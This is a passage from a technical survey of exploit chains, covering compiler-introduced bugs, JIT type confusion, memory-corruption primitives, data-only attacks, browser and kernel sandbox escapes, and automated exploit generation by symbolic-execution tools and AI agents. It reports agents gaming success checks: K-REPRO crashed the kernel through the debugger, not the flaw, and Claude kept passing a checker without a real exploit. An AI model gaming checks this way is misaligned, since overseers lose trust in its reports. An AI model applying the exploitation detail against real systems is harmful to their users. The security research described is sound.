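| Added instructions that were unsafe in that setting | 25 |
| Let sensitive data outlast or leave its intended place | 21 |
| Changed the order of operations | 10 |
| Broke a guarantee about timing | 5 |
| Opened a leak through the processor's advance guesses | 1 |

The three classes that D'Silva and colleagues described would cover about 69% of these bugs. The bugs they leave out include those in which the compiler changes the order of operations. In one database, the source code checked that a divisor was not zero before dividing, and called an error function that never returned if the check failed. The compiler assumed this function would return, which meant the division would always happen, so on one type of processor the compiler moved the division ahead of the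 check.

The 122 bugs can't show how common the problem is in software generally, because they come from C code, reports that users chose to make and a single operating system kernel. The consequences can go beyond a crash. Xu and colleagues mention an exploit from a 2020 hacking contest in which a compiler had removed a null check. The contestants turned the missing check into a use-after-free, where a program uses memory it has already freed, and escaped Chrome's sandbox with it.

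They also surveyed 62 programmers, researchers and students with an average of seven years' experience in C. About 90% knew of undefined behaviour, but only 48% knew that compilers optimise as if it never occurs, and 42% knew that this could create security bugs. Respondents rated who was responsible for bugs involving undefined behaviour on a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer) to 9 (entirely the compiler), and the average was 5.8, close to the midpoint.

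Wang and colleagues find some merit in both sides' arguments. The programs do break the language's rules, but the rules are subtle, and programmers rarely want their safety checks removed. The C standard lists more than 200 kinds of undefined behaviour, and Xu and colleagues report that about 180 of them could lead to bugs of this type, so it is unrealistic to expect programmers to avoid them all by being careful.

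### Guesses and guards in JIT compilers

JavaScript engines face a different problem because an attacker can write the program they compile. A malicious web page can choose the code, the data and how often each part runs, whereas someone attacking an already compiled C program usually controls only its input. A parser can confirm that a script is well formed, but no algorithm can determine in general what a script will do, so the engine has to run it anyway and keep it within bounds.

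The JIT compiler speculates that values will keep the types they have had so far, and it uses tests called guards to check this. To save time, it leaves out any guard that its analysis finds unnecessary, which is safe only if the analysis is right.

An online shop, for example, might have a function that adds up the prices in a basket. Each item has a slot for its price. After thousands of calls in which that slot has held a plain number, the compiler writes fast code that checks the item's layout once and then reads the slot as a number. The function then applies a discount and reads the price again. The compiler can leave out a second check if the discount step cannot change the item's layout.

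Suppose that the compiler's rules wrongly list the discount step as unable to change anything. On a malicious page, this step replaces the price with a piece of text. Text is too big for the slot, so the slot holds the address where the text is stored. A guard would have detected the new layout and returned to the slower code, which handles text properly. Without the guard, the fast code reads the address as if it were a price and gives the script a number that should have stayed hidden.

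This is type confusion, in which a program treats a piece of data as a different kind of object than it is. The confusion can also work in the other direction, when the fast code expects an object, finds a number the script chose, and treats that number as the object's address. Lee and Brumley include both abilities among the primitives that exploit developers build inside V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. One missing guard can be more useful to an attacker than one stray write, as the price example shows, because the script can repeat the confusion with values of its choice.

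The same kind of error can make a compiler remove a bounds check, for example if it calculates that an index into a ten-element array can never exceed 9 when it can reach 10.

Who is at fault is less disputable in JavaScript than in C. JavaScript never allows a script to read an address as a number or access memory outside an array, so if the compiled code permits either, the engine has a bug. The reasoning that goes wrong is similar in both languages. The compiler concludes that a check can never matter and removes it.

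### Why reviews and tests miss these faults

A reviewer who reads only the source sees the check, the password wipe or the ordinary script, because the fault exists only in the machine code, and perhaps only in the code from one version of one compiler. Postgres developers tested a risky division in 2006 and concluded that it seemed fine. Wang and colleagues believe the developers tested it on a 32-bit system, where a library function handled the overflow silently. On 64-bit systems, the processor's division instruction stopped the program, so an attacker could crash the server with a database query.

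A testing tool can miss a bug if it is built on the same mistaken assumption as the program. KLEE, which generates test cases automatically, treated signed integers as wrapping around on overflow. A check that relied on wrapping therefore worked in KLEE, even though gcc would remove it from the released program.

A test of a JIT compiler can miss a fault if it runs a function only once, because the interpreter normally handles that run and returns the right answer. The compiler produces the faulty code only after many runs, and that code may fail only if the types then change in a particular way.

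A test may reach the faulty code without producing any obvious sign of a fault. In the shop example, the basket total would be strange, but the browser would keep running. Lee and Brumley report that JIT bugs rarely cause crashes, which removes a signal that would help an AI agent tell whether it is making progress. The public models in their tests built no primitives from these bugs. Memory-error detectors also help only to a limited extent, because developers build them into the engine's own code, so they do not automatically cover the machine code that the engine generates while it runs.

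Ordinary compilers can also introduce security bugs that don't cause a crash. About half of the bugs Xu and colleagues collected could cause crashes, but a fifth leaked information and a tenth bypassed a security check. In *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, Oh and Kim search for such bugs by altering a program's code partway through compilation, then testing the result with many generated inputs. They found 23 new cases in one version of LLVM, the compiler framework behind clang, and all were silent logic errors.

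Existing compiler options catch only some of these problems. When Xu and colleagues tried them on the bugs they had reproduced, standard warnings caught 20% of the bugs involving undefined behaviour in gcc and 27% in clang. A runtime tool for detecting undefined behaviour caught about a third. Turning off optimisation prevented or caught 68% of all the bugs in gcc and 80% in clang, but made programs take roughly three times as long to run. More thorough remedies, such as compilers with mathematical proofs of security, remain specialised.

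Fixes can also stop working when the compiler changes. Linux developers found that gcc could remove the code that wiped sensitive data from the kernel's random number generator. They replaced that code with a function that the compiler was supposed to leave alone. The function later needed one repair because of a new optimisation in gcc and another when people compiled the kernel with clang.

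## From corrupted memory to higher privileges

A missing check in a parser or in compiled code often leads to a stray memory read or write. To continue the chain, the attacker has to turn that single access into one they can repeat on demand. Even full control of one process may be only a starting point. A browser's renderer, for example, has few privileges of its own.

### Kinds of memory error

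According to Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013) in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, every memory corruption exploit begins when a pointer (a stored memory address) becomes invalid and the program then reads or writes through it.

In a spatial error, the pointer leaves the bounds of its object. If a program has room for ten names and writes an eleventh, the extra name overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Such an overflow writes to adjacent memory continuously, whereas a faulty index can reach a distant position without changing the memory in between.

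In a temporal error, the program frees an object's memory but keeps the pointer to it. The error becomes useful to an attacker once a new object occupies the same memory. The program treats the new object as the old one, and if their layouts differ, it may use an attacker-supplied number as an address. Type confusion can have the same effect even though the program has freed nothing.

A program may also read memory before writing to it, and so pick up data left over from earlier use. These errors can only cause bad reads, not bad writes, but Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, estimate that they make up about 10% of recent zero-days.

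A race condition is a timing flaw that can cause either a spatial or a temporal error. It occurs when two parts of a program run at once and the result depends on which acts first. In a double fetch, for example, a program reads a length from shared memory, checks that it is small enough, and then reads it again to copy the data. If another part of the program changes the length between the two reads, the copy uses an unchecked value. Each line of the code looks correct and most runs cause no error, so a race is hard to find in testing and less reliable for an attacker to exploit.

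### From a stray access to a dependable one

A dependable read or write lets the attacker choose the location, works repeatedly and leaves the process running. Lee and Brumley test AI agents for this in ExploitBench. To check for a read primitive, their grading program puts a random number somewhere in memory and passes the location to the agent's function, which must return the number. The test runs several times with different memory layouts, so a function that worked once by luck will fail.

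An attacker can turn a stray write into dependable memory access by corrupting the records a program keeps about its own data. An array's record, for instance, holds the address of its contents and their length, and a bounds check compares each requested position with that length. If a stray write increases the stored length, the check accepts positions beyond the array's real end, and a script can repeatedly read or write there with ordinary array operations. If the attacker can also change the stored address, the script can use the array to access memory at the new address.

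Szekeres and colleagues describe a loop in which one memory error corrupts a pointer and using that pointer causes another error. They list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 against software such as Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash. Three of the exploits obtained secret addresses by enlarging the stored length of a piece of text and then reading it.

A stray read can do more than leak data. If a program reads an address from the wrong place and then uses it, the attacker has redirected the program without writing anything. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a whole line of research on bounds checking missed such attacks because it covered only writes, on the assumption that memory corruption needs a bad write. They drew an attack graph for memory errors alone, with more than 50 steps that a defence could block, and found that bad reads and bad writes can lead to much the same results.

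### The order of primitives

Exploit developers usually collect primitives in order of strength. Each one makes another possible and undermines an assumption behind some defence.

| Ability | What it makes possible next | Assumption that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking an address | Aiming a later read, write or jump | ASLR: the attacker doesn't know where code and data are |
| Limited access, near the flaw or within one region | Changing the records that govern other accesses | Bounds and type checks: the stored lengths and types are correct |
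| Access to any address in the process | Taking secrets, changing decisions, or replacing an address that the program will jump to | Canaries and the heap sandbox: secret values stay secret, and memory outside the region is out of reach |
| Control of execution | Using all of the process's rights against the next boundary | Control-flow integrity: the program follows only the paths its developers intended |

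ExploitBench arranges 16 abilities in five tiers. The lowest two cover reaching the faulty code and triggering the flaw. Its order differs slightly from the table's because it places limited access below address leaks. In V8, an attacker typically first learns where objects are inside the heap sandbox. These positions are only offsets, so they don't reveal where the rest of the process is in memory. Leaks that defeat ASLR are in the next tier up, along with access to any address. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study using the same benchmark, reports separately how often agents reach the top two tiers, because several public models gain limited access but struggle to get further.

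Attackers can also have different degrees of control over execution. Those who can jump to any instruction can produce almost any behaviour by combining pieces of the program's own code. Many control-flow defences restrict redirected calls to the start of a function. Jacobs and colleagues treat this as a weaker form of control that can still be enough to make a program compute whatever the attacker wants, especially if it is a large C++ program with many small functions.

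### Why a leak often decides the outcome

To redirect a program by replacing a stored code address, an attacker generally needs to know where that address is stored and which address to put there. ASLR hides both. If a system can load a library at any of 2²⁸ positions, a blind guess has about a 1 in 268 million chance of succeeding, and a wrong guess usually crashes the process. But the system moves the library as a single block, so an attacker who learns the address of one known function can work out the addresses of all the others. A flaw that reveals a single eight-byte address can therefore make a chain reliable when it would otherwise almost always fail.

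All six exploits listed by Szekeres and colleagues relied on such a leak. Five of them attacked software that runs scripts. Addresses change when a program restarts, so the attacker must use the leaked address while the same process is still running. A script can do this by reading the address and adapting the rest of the attack. The sixth exploit, against the file server ProFTPD, had no script and had to get the information back over the network, hidden in a status message.

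Addresses are not the only knowledge an attacker may need. Jacobs and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- where the code is
- what the code contains
- where the data is
- what the data means

Researchers have designed defences that hide the first three, but few that hide the fourth. An attacker with a copy of the program can usually work out which value marks a user as an administrator.

Some attacks don't need a leaked address. On 32-bit machines, the system can choose from so few positions in memory that an attacker may be able to try them all. An overflow into a neighbouring variable doesn't require an address at all, because the distance between the buffer and the variable stays the same wherever the system puts them.

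### Attacks that change only data

*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains data-only attacks with the example of a login program that stores the user's password next to a variable recording whether the user has logged in. An overlong password overflows into the variable and changes it to "true". The program then runs its normal code for a logged-in user. The attacker has added no code and changed no code address, so control-flow integrity does not detect the attack.

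In a well-known case, the old file server wu-ftpd briefly took on administrator rights to set up a connection, then went back to the ordinary user's identity, which it read from memory. An attacker who changed the stored identity number to zero, the administrator's number, made the server keep its administrator rights. *Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) uses this case to separate a program's memory into a control plane, which directly determines where execution goes, and a data plane, which contains everything else. Control-flow defences protect only the control plane.

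*Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) reviews the kinds of data worth attacking. Earlier researchers had identified four: configuration settings, user identities, input that has already passed a check, and the yes-or-no values that programs use to make decisions. For example, if an attacker changes a file name after the program has approved it, the program opens a file it would have refused.

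These examples each change only a value or two. Hu and colleagues showed that data-only attacks can do much more, contrary to what researchers had believed for years. Ordinary programs constantly add, copy and compare values, often inside loops. If a memory error lets an attacker choose the values and keep the loop running, the attacker can use the program's own operations as the instructions of a new program. The researchers searched nine real applications and found 7,518 usable operations and 5,052 loops that could link them. Eight of the nine had the operations needed for arbitrary computation, and the researchers confirmed for two that such attacks could be Turing-complete, meaning they could in principle perform any computation.

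They also built three complete attacks, all of which worked with ASLR on and with data memory barred from running as code. One got past ASLR without leaking any addresses, because the hijacked operations used the secret addresses inside the program. Another took more than 700 interactions with the program to reach its goal. Linking the operations still required much human intuition, although Chong describes a later tool that builds such attacks automatically from a description of the attacker's goal.

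What a data-only attack can achieve depends on the program, because the attack can use only operations the program already performs, on execution paths it could legitimately take. Jacobs and colleagues consider the method practical mainly because many programs make powerful requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or change a user's rights, using values that an attacker may be able to alter.

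These attacks are hard to defend against because, as Szekeres and colleagues point out, a compiler can list every place where a program stores a code address, but only someone who understands the program can say which variables matter for security. A general defence therefore has to protect every variable, which adds a lot of overhead. Chong cites one combination of memory-safety tools that increased running time by an average of 116%. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences with an overhead above about 10% rarely came into wide use.

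### The V8 heap sandbox

Every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in real attacks between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and 60% of those vulnerabilities were in V8. V8's developers cite these figures to explain why they built the heap sandbox. They concluded that they couldn't prevent every logic error in such a complex engine, so they tried to limit what attackers could do with corrupted memory.

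V8 reserves one terabyte of address space and stores 40-bit offsets into it in place of raw addresses. Since 40 bits can address only 2⁴⁰ bytes, or one terabyte, even a completely corrupted offset still points inside the region. V8 also limits the stored sizes of buffers. Objects refer to anything outside the region by indexes into protected tables. According to Esage, one of these tables also labels its entries by type, so a corrupted index can select only another entry of the same type.

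According to V8's documentation, the developers assume that an attacker can change any memory in the sandbox at any moment, including while other code is reading it. They also assume that the attacker can read memory outside the sandbox, for example by measuring the processor's behaviour. Only harmful writes outside the sandbox count as violations, so an address leak, which many other exploit chains depend on, doesn't break this boundary. The drawback is that the heap sandbox doesn't protect secrets elsewhere in the process.

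Code outside the sandbox, including the built-in functions that every script can call, still reads data from a heap that an attacker controls. V8's developers describe a function that creates a list with room for all of an object's properties, then copies in the properties stored directly in the object. The number of properties stored directly in the object normally can't exceed the total. But both numbers may be in the sandbox, where an attacker can change either one, and the function may then write past the end of a list that lies outside the sandbox. Before the sandbox existed, developers could reasonably assume that the engine's records agreed with one another. Code outside the sandbox now has to check them as carefully as any untrusted input.

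*Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* describes a systematic search for such mistakes. Ordinary testing tools feed a program strange scripts, which mostly reveals flaws inside the sandbox. The researchers instead altered values when code outside the sandbox loaded them from inside it, as an attacker with full control of the heap could. They found 19 security bugs, including overflows, uses of freed memory and double fetches.

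These are ordinary memory errors, and a safer programming language or an explicit bounds check can prevent most of them. Neither measure stops a compiler from analyzing a script incorrectly. V8's developers therefore hope that the sandbox will eventually be easier to defend than V8 itself. In the meantime, it adds a step for the attacker. OffensiveCon's *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024) describes the typical chain as a bug in V8, then one in the heap sandbox, then one in the sandbox around the whole process.

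### The captured renderer

An attacker who escapes the heap sandbox and gains control of execution can run any machine code in the renderer. The process sandbox relies on the operating system to deny the process's requests and isn't designed to stop the code from running.

On Windows, the renderer has almost no access rights and can't start other processes. It runs on a separate, invisible desktop so that it can't send window messages to other programs. Chromium's developers acknowledge some exceptions. Disks in the old FAT format have no file permissions, for example, so the renderer's lack of rights doesn't protect the files on them.

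The attacker can still use whatever the renderer needs to work, including the page's own data, resources the browser process has opened for it, messages to other processes, and the remaining system calls. The page's data may be valuable, particularly on Android, where several sites may share a renderer. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome on Android by default isolates only the sites that users log into.

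To reach the rest of the computer, the attacker needs a flaw in a more privileged program that handles the renderer's messages, or in the kernel, which handles its system calls. The sandbox can't block all of these messages and system calls, because the renderer needs some of them to load and display pages.

### Messages to more privileged processes

A compromised renderer can send messages that its original code would never send. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* therefore sets out what the browser process must refuse. The renderer should not be able to read another site's cookies or passwords, turn on the microphone without permission, or make the address bar show a false address.

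The main safeguard is that the browser process checks a renderer's requests against its own record of which site that renderer may display. If a renderer for a recipe site requests a bank's cookies and identifies its page as the bank's, the browser process can reject the request. For some mismatches, it also shuts the renderer down. Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* calls a renderer restricted in this way "locked" to a site.

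This can fail in two ways. The browser process may accept data without a necessary check, which lets the attacker get an improper request approved without corrupting any memory. Or the code that handles the message may contain a memory error, and the attacker can repeat the same steps from stray access to dependable primitive in a process with more privileges. In 2026, Esage reported such memory errors in both the browser process and the separate process that handles network traffic.

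The checks also have known gaps. Chromium's threat model lists forged user actions as only partly solved. A page normally needs a real click before it can open new windows, but a compromised renderer can falsely report one. The browser process trusts the renderer that runs Chrome's developer tools, because those tools must be able to change any page. Chrome keeps that renderer separate from the ones that display websites.

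An attacker could also target Chrome's graphics process instead of the browser process. It has a sandbox too, but it needs access to the graphics driver, and Esage notes that this exposes a large amount of driver code. An attacker's best route may therefore be through a process that has few formal rights but can reach complicated code.

### The kernel

Kernel privilege escalation exploits a flaw in the kernel, letting an attacker bypass the browser process. Every permitted system call makes the kernel run its own code, with full privileges, on values the caller supplied. If that code contains a memory error, an unprivileged process may be able to read or change the kernel's memory.

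The kernel enforces the limits on all other programs, so an attacker may not need to run new code inside it. The kernel keeps a record of which user each process belongs to and what the process may do. If an attacker can change that record, the kernel's checks still work as designed but approve the attacker's requests. This is a data-only attack on user identity, like the one on wu-ftpd, but it affects the whole machine.

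The attacker still has to find the right record even though the kernel's position in memory is randomized, so success can again depend on a leaked address. A failed attempt can crash the entire system, whereas one in a browser's renderer may only close a tab. Race conditions are also a concern, because the kernel serves many processes at once. The Linux kernel flaws in ExploitGym, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, include both memory errors and data races.

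To make sure that agents really escalate their privileges, Wang and colleagues run the agent's process in a sandbox inside a virtual machine and put the secret it must fetch on a raw disk device in the same machine. A Linux feature called user namespaces lets an ordinary process act as administrator within its own closed compartment, where it can, for example, set up private network connections. An administrator of this kind can't read the disk, so the agent has to exploit the kernel itself.

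User namespaces also let ordinary processes reach kernel functions that the kernel normally reserves for administrators. A flaw in one of those functions may be exploitable only on machines that allow ordinary processes to use user namespaces. Wang and colleagues therefore treat access to user namespaces as a setting that they can turn on or off. Esage lists user namespaces among the things Chrome uses on Linux to build the renderer's sandbox, so a feature that helps confine a captured renderer can also give other programs on the machine more of the kernel to attack.

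## How programs and AI agents build exploits

Since the 2000s, researchers have automated parts of exploit development in two ways. The older systems translate a program into logical conditions and search for an input that satisfies them. AI agents read the code, try something and use the result to decide what to try next.

### Working backwards from a patch

A security patch can show an attacker what was wrong with the old version of a program. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that used this information to generate exploits automatically. It compared the two versions, looked for checks that only the new one made, and searched for an input that would fail one of them. It then ran the old version on that input to confirm that the program broke a safety rule.

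The method worked on five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. At the time, it took about a day for 80% of computers using Windows Update to check for a new patch, so someone who received a patch early could, in principle, attack machines that did not have it yet.

Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. Errata Security objected in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) that a working exploit takes many steps, and that Brumley's system automated only one, and only in certain cases.

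### Exploits as constraints

Most later systems used symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown, x, instead of a particular value. The tool follows one path through the program and records the conditions x must meet for the program to take that path. It then passes these conditions to a solver, which searches for a value of x that satisfies all of them or shows that none exists.

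A scaled-down version of an example by Brumley and colleagues shows how this works. A program stores numbers in 8 bits, so adding 1 to 255 gives 0. It reads a number x and reserves s bytes of memory, where s is x + 2 if x is even and x + 3 if x is odd. The rest of the program assumes that s is greater than x. On the path for even numbers, an input triggers the bug if it satisfies three conditions:

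x mod 2 = 0, s = (x + 2) mod 256, s ≤ x

The only solution is x = 254, for which the program reserves 0 bytes. On the path for odd numbers, the solutions are 253, for which it also reserves 0 bytes, and 255, for which it reserves 2.

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, added a second requirement. Their system, called AEG for "automatic exploit generation", looked for an input x that satisfied this equation:

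Π_bug(x) ∧ Π_exploit(x) = true

The symbol ∧ means "and". The bug condition, Π_bug, holds if x makes the program break a safety rule, for example by writing outside a buffer. The exploit condition, Π_exploit, holds if x also produces the effect the attacker wants. AEG required the program to jump to an address the attacker chose and run the attacker's code there.

Suppose an attacker can exploit the bug in the toy program only if the program reserves at least one byte. This adds the exploit condition s ≥ 1. Of the three values that trigger the bug (253, 254 and 255), only 255 meets this condition.

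AEG searched the source code for bugs, because source code is easier to analyse, and then ran the compiled program to learn where its data was in memory. Source code alone may not show whether a bug can be exploited. For instance, copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte array is a bug, but it is usually harmless because many compilers round the array up to 16 bytes. Finally, AEG solved the combined equation and ran the program with the solution as input to confirm that the exploit worked.

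The system produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, taking just under two minutes per exploit on average. Two of the exploits used zero-days. Ten exploits needed no help from the user. Five needed a hint, such as the start of a suitable input or the fact that an email address contains an "@" sign. For the last, the user had to supply an almost complete web request.

### From Mayhem to the kernel

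The same research group then built Mayhem, which needed only the compiled program. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) reports using it to exploit 29 vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows programs, two of them previously undocumented.

In another test, the group fuzzed 1,168 programs from the Debian operating system for 13 minutes, running them on many random or extreme inputs and watching for failures. This turned up 52 distinct bugs. According to the group's overview, *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014), manual checks showed that five would let an attacker take control of the program. Mayhem wrote exploits for four of the five, taking 28 seconds at most.

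DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest for this kind of automation called the Cyber Grand Challenge. Brumley (2018) says that more than 100 US teams registered and that the first prize was $2 million. In the final on 4 August 2016, seven systems competed to find flaws without human help. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page says they did so on a purpose-built network with no outside connection. Mayhem won, and DARPA (2016) reported that it was the first machine invited to compete in the hacking tournament at the DEF CON conference.

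Other researchers worked on flaws that Mayhem's method handled poorly. Sean Heelan had combined symbolic execution with a solver in 2009. He later wrote, when introducing his PhD thesis, that this approach works on poorly protected devices but is not a reasonable way to generate exploits in the real world. His later work dealt with overflows in the heap memory of language interpreters. An overflow there is useful only if a suitable object lies next to the buffer, so his tools searched by trial and error for harmless operations that would put one there. FUZE (2018) and KOOBE (2020) partly automated the writing of Linux kernel exploits, FUZE for uses of freed memory and KOOBE for writes outside an object's bounds. Both started from an input that already triggered a known flaw.

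### Why these systems stalled

The number of paths through a program grows too quickly for a tool to check them all. Each branch can double the number, so 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion paths, and a loop can produce an unlimited number. AEG reduced the search by skipping inputs too short to overflow any buffer. It also prioritized paths where it had already found a harmless bug, since one programming mistake suggests others nearby.

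Mayhem balanced memory use against speed by switching between two ways of exploring a program's paths. A tool that copies itself at every branch soon runs out of memory. A tool that follows one path at a time must restart the program for each path, and may repeat millions of instructions before it reaches anything new. By combining the two methods, Mayhem ran 2 to 10 times faster than a tool that always restarted. Even so, in early 2013 these tools could typically handle programs the size of common Linux utilities, but not a web browser.

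Solvers handled most problems quickly but failed on a few. In one experiment with 5.6 million queries, the solver took a second or less on 99.98% of those it completed. Mayhem failed on the fifth exploitable Debian bug because the solver couldn't handle one condition. The researchers found that the condition was unnecessary, and once they removed it, Mayhem produced an exploit in under five seconds.

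The systems also relied on fixed templates. AEG covered only stack overflows and format-string flaws. In a format-string flaw, a program treats a user's text as instructions for printing. AEG had two ways to exploit each kind of flaw and tried about 20 stored pieces of attack code in turn. Researchers had to write new conditions for any other kind. Avgerinos and colleagues left out integer overflows, such as the one in the toy program, because these overflows usually do harm only when the program later uses the wrong number to reserve or access memory.

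AEG's equation describes one input to one program with one goal, which is a serious limitation for building exploit chains. An attacker facing ASLR, for example, may first need a different flaw to leak an address. A chaining system would have to run the first exploit, extract the address, and use it in a new set of conditions. If the next flaw is in the kernel, those conditions concern different code, memory and inputs. In attack-graph terms, AEG could test whether one flaw led to a fixed goal, but it did not keep a running record of what the attacker had gained. AEG was not designed to defeat ASLR, although one of its two attack methods still worked if the computer randomized the location of the stack but not of the standard C library. A related tool by some of the same researchers could adapt a working exploit to get around ASLR and the ban on running data as code, but only if at least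 20 kilobytes of the program's code stayed at a predictable address.

### The agent's loop

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on security agents and describes how an agent repeatedly observes, reasons and acts. In exploit development, the agent reads code and forms a hypothesis, such as that a program uses a length without checking it. It then writes a test, runs it and looks at the output. If the program rejects the test message early, the agent can read the code that rejected it, correct the message and try again.

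A separate program usually checks whether the agent has succeeded. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. To pass, its exploit had to read a secret file and copy the contents to another file. A script in that engine should not be able to do either. The engine ran in a test program without some of the defences of a real browser.

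*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes K-REPRO, an agent that receives a Linux kernel patch and tries to trigger the flaw it fixes, using the kernel version just before the patch. The agent can search the source code, run programs in a virtual machine and inspect the kernel's memory with a debugger. It made about 130 tool calls per flaw and tried an average of seven versions of its test program. Only 6 of its 56 successes came on the first version.

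*A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents VulnSage, which divides the work among several agents. One looks for places where outside data might reach a dangerous operation. Another writes a candidate exploit, and a third runs it. If the exploit fails, further agents either suggest a correction or conclude that the original alert was false. A supervising agent chooses which agent to use next.

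### What agents add

Agents can combine information that the older systems had to handle separately or ignore. The patch-based system of 2008 compared compiled code and had no information about why a developer had made a change. K-REPRO also received the developer's note explaining the patch, and its success rate fell from 56% to 39% when Pu and colleagues removed these notes. The drop was greatest where the note had explained how to trigger the flaw, although only 8 of the 100 notes did so.

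Like AEG, VulnSage collects the conditions an exploit must satisfy, but it writes them in ordinary language. This helps with requirements that are hard to express as equations. An exploit for one Java library had to supply an object built from other objects, with about a dozen possible types for each part. Some choices caused an error, and others silently replaced the attacker's value with a safe one. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model can often choose well because it has seen how developers normally use such objects.

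An agent can also change its plan when a step fails. In one case, K-REPRO sent the kernel a badly formed message, then switched to a standard command-line tool that built the message correctly. When the researchers removed that tool and reran the test, the agent read the kernel code that receives such messages and fixed its own message. Claude also began with one Firefox flaw and moved to another while keeping the same overall plan. This flexibility matters for exploit chains because an agent can look for a second flaw that can use whatever the first one yields, even if nobody predicted it.

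### Results from VulnSage and K-REPRO

Chen and colleagues tested VulnSage on 475 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. It produced 254 exploits, 53% more than the 166 produced by the best older tool, which uses symbolic execution. The paper reports the improvement as 34.64% because it divides the difference by VulnSage's total instead of the older tool's.

Much of VulnSage's advantage over the older tool came from finding more flaws. Of 137 vulnerabilities that both tools detected, VulnSage exploited 134 and the older tool 118. The model also affected the result. The main test used Qwen3-Max, from September 2025. With a 2024 version of GPT-4o, VulnSage produced only 212 exploits.

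The researchers then ran VulnSage on about 140,000 JavaScript and Java packages. It exploited 183 vulnerabilities, including 146 zero-days. On average, each alert took about 8 minutes and cost $0.97. These flaws let an attacker run commands, read files or change settings through a badly designed library. None involved memory corruption. VulnSage looked for single flaws rather than chains.

K-REPRO worked on harder targets but had the easier goal of crashing the Linux kernel. It was tested on 100 flaws from a Google programme that pays researchers for working kernel exploits. Using GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent triggered 56 of the flaws in one run, at an average of 19 minutes and $4 per flaw. Repeated runs raised the total to 64. To build an exploit, the agent would still have had to turn the crash into a reliable primitive.

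The results don't seem to depend on the model remembering published exploits. K-REPRO triggered 59% of the flaws patched before the model's training cutoff and 52% of those patched later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The agent had more trouble with race conditions, which depend on timing, and succeeded on 29% of them compared with 64% of other flaws.

Pu and colleagues also compared K-REPRO with SyzDirect, a fuzzing tool that steers its inputs towards the patched code. They used an older set of 100 flaws, of which they could rebuild 85. K-REPRO triggered 57 of those 85, and its successes took 17 minutes on average. SyzDirect had triggered 42 of the full 100, with ten attempts at each, and its successes took almost 12 hours. The sets differ by only 15 flaws, too few to explain the difference in speed.

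### What goes wrong

Agents sometimes guess a value or a cause and build on it without checking. Pu and colleagues studied 13 flaws that K-REPRO never triggered, and in 8 cases the agent had misunderstood the flaw. One patch and its note mentioned only one kind of kernel object, so the agent tried to corrupt that object, but the flaw actually corrupted a related one. The debugger didn't help much with such mistakes. It correctly showed that the agent's tests were reaching the right code, and removing the debugger lowered the success rate by only one percentage point.

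A model can use error messages to correct some of its guesses. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o passed unsuitable values to two parts of a Java library and, after seeing the resulting error, fixed only one. VulnSage therefore uses separate agents to study each failure. Without them, it produced 31% fewer exploits for the known JavaScript flaws.

An agent can also get stuck in a loop. On some difficult inputs, VulnSage kept revising a candidate that could never work, when starting again might have succeeded. Such loops make failures expensive. K-REPRO spent an average of $2.49 per success and $5.96 per failure.

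The most misleading errors are false successes. In four cases, K-REPRO used the debugger to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly, which caused a crash without using the flaw. Pu and colleagues counted these as failures and added rules to detect them. Ben Asher and colleagues had to strengthen their checker several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit. VulnSage rejects any candidate exploit that runs the forbidden command itself instead of making the vulnerable library run it.

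A check can correctly confirm that a program reaches a suspect operation without showing that the package is vulnerable. VulnSage produced 672 such programs for real packages, but only 183 of them demonstrated a vulnerability. For example, running a command is not a flaw in a library designed to run commands. A person may still have to decide what the developers intended, which is the same difficulty Dullien identified in defining weird states.

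### The scale of a long run

Claude's Firefox exploit came from about 350 runs, in which the researchers gave the model various hints about where to look. It turned only two of dozens of bugs into exploits. Five other Claude models failed completely.

In July 2026, the security company Hacktron asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to build an exploit chain for a recent version of Chrome, using flaws that Chrome's developers had already fixed. According to Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, the model finished in three days with "limited nudges" from a person, at a cost of $1,596.89.

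The main agent handed parts of the task to 74 sub-agents, which are further copies of the model. Together, the main agent and sub-agents took in about 2.1 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and wrote about 6 million. The input is so large partly because a model takes in its working text again at each step. The sub-agents accounted for 61% of the input and 67% of the output.

No model can fit that much text in its context window, so the agents replaced their working text with a summary 70 times during the run. In the main agent, each summary reduced about 263,000 tokens to 19,000 on average, and the details remained in files that the agents could reopen.

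Hacktron gave the same task to GPT-5.6 Sol Medium and Grok 4.5, but stopped both because they were making no progress. With only one reported success, the test can't show how often Sol Ultra would finish such a chain. The price also doesn't include the time of the person who supervised Sol Ultra.

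## Chains built by people and by AI agents

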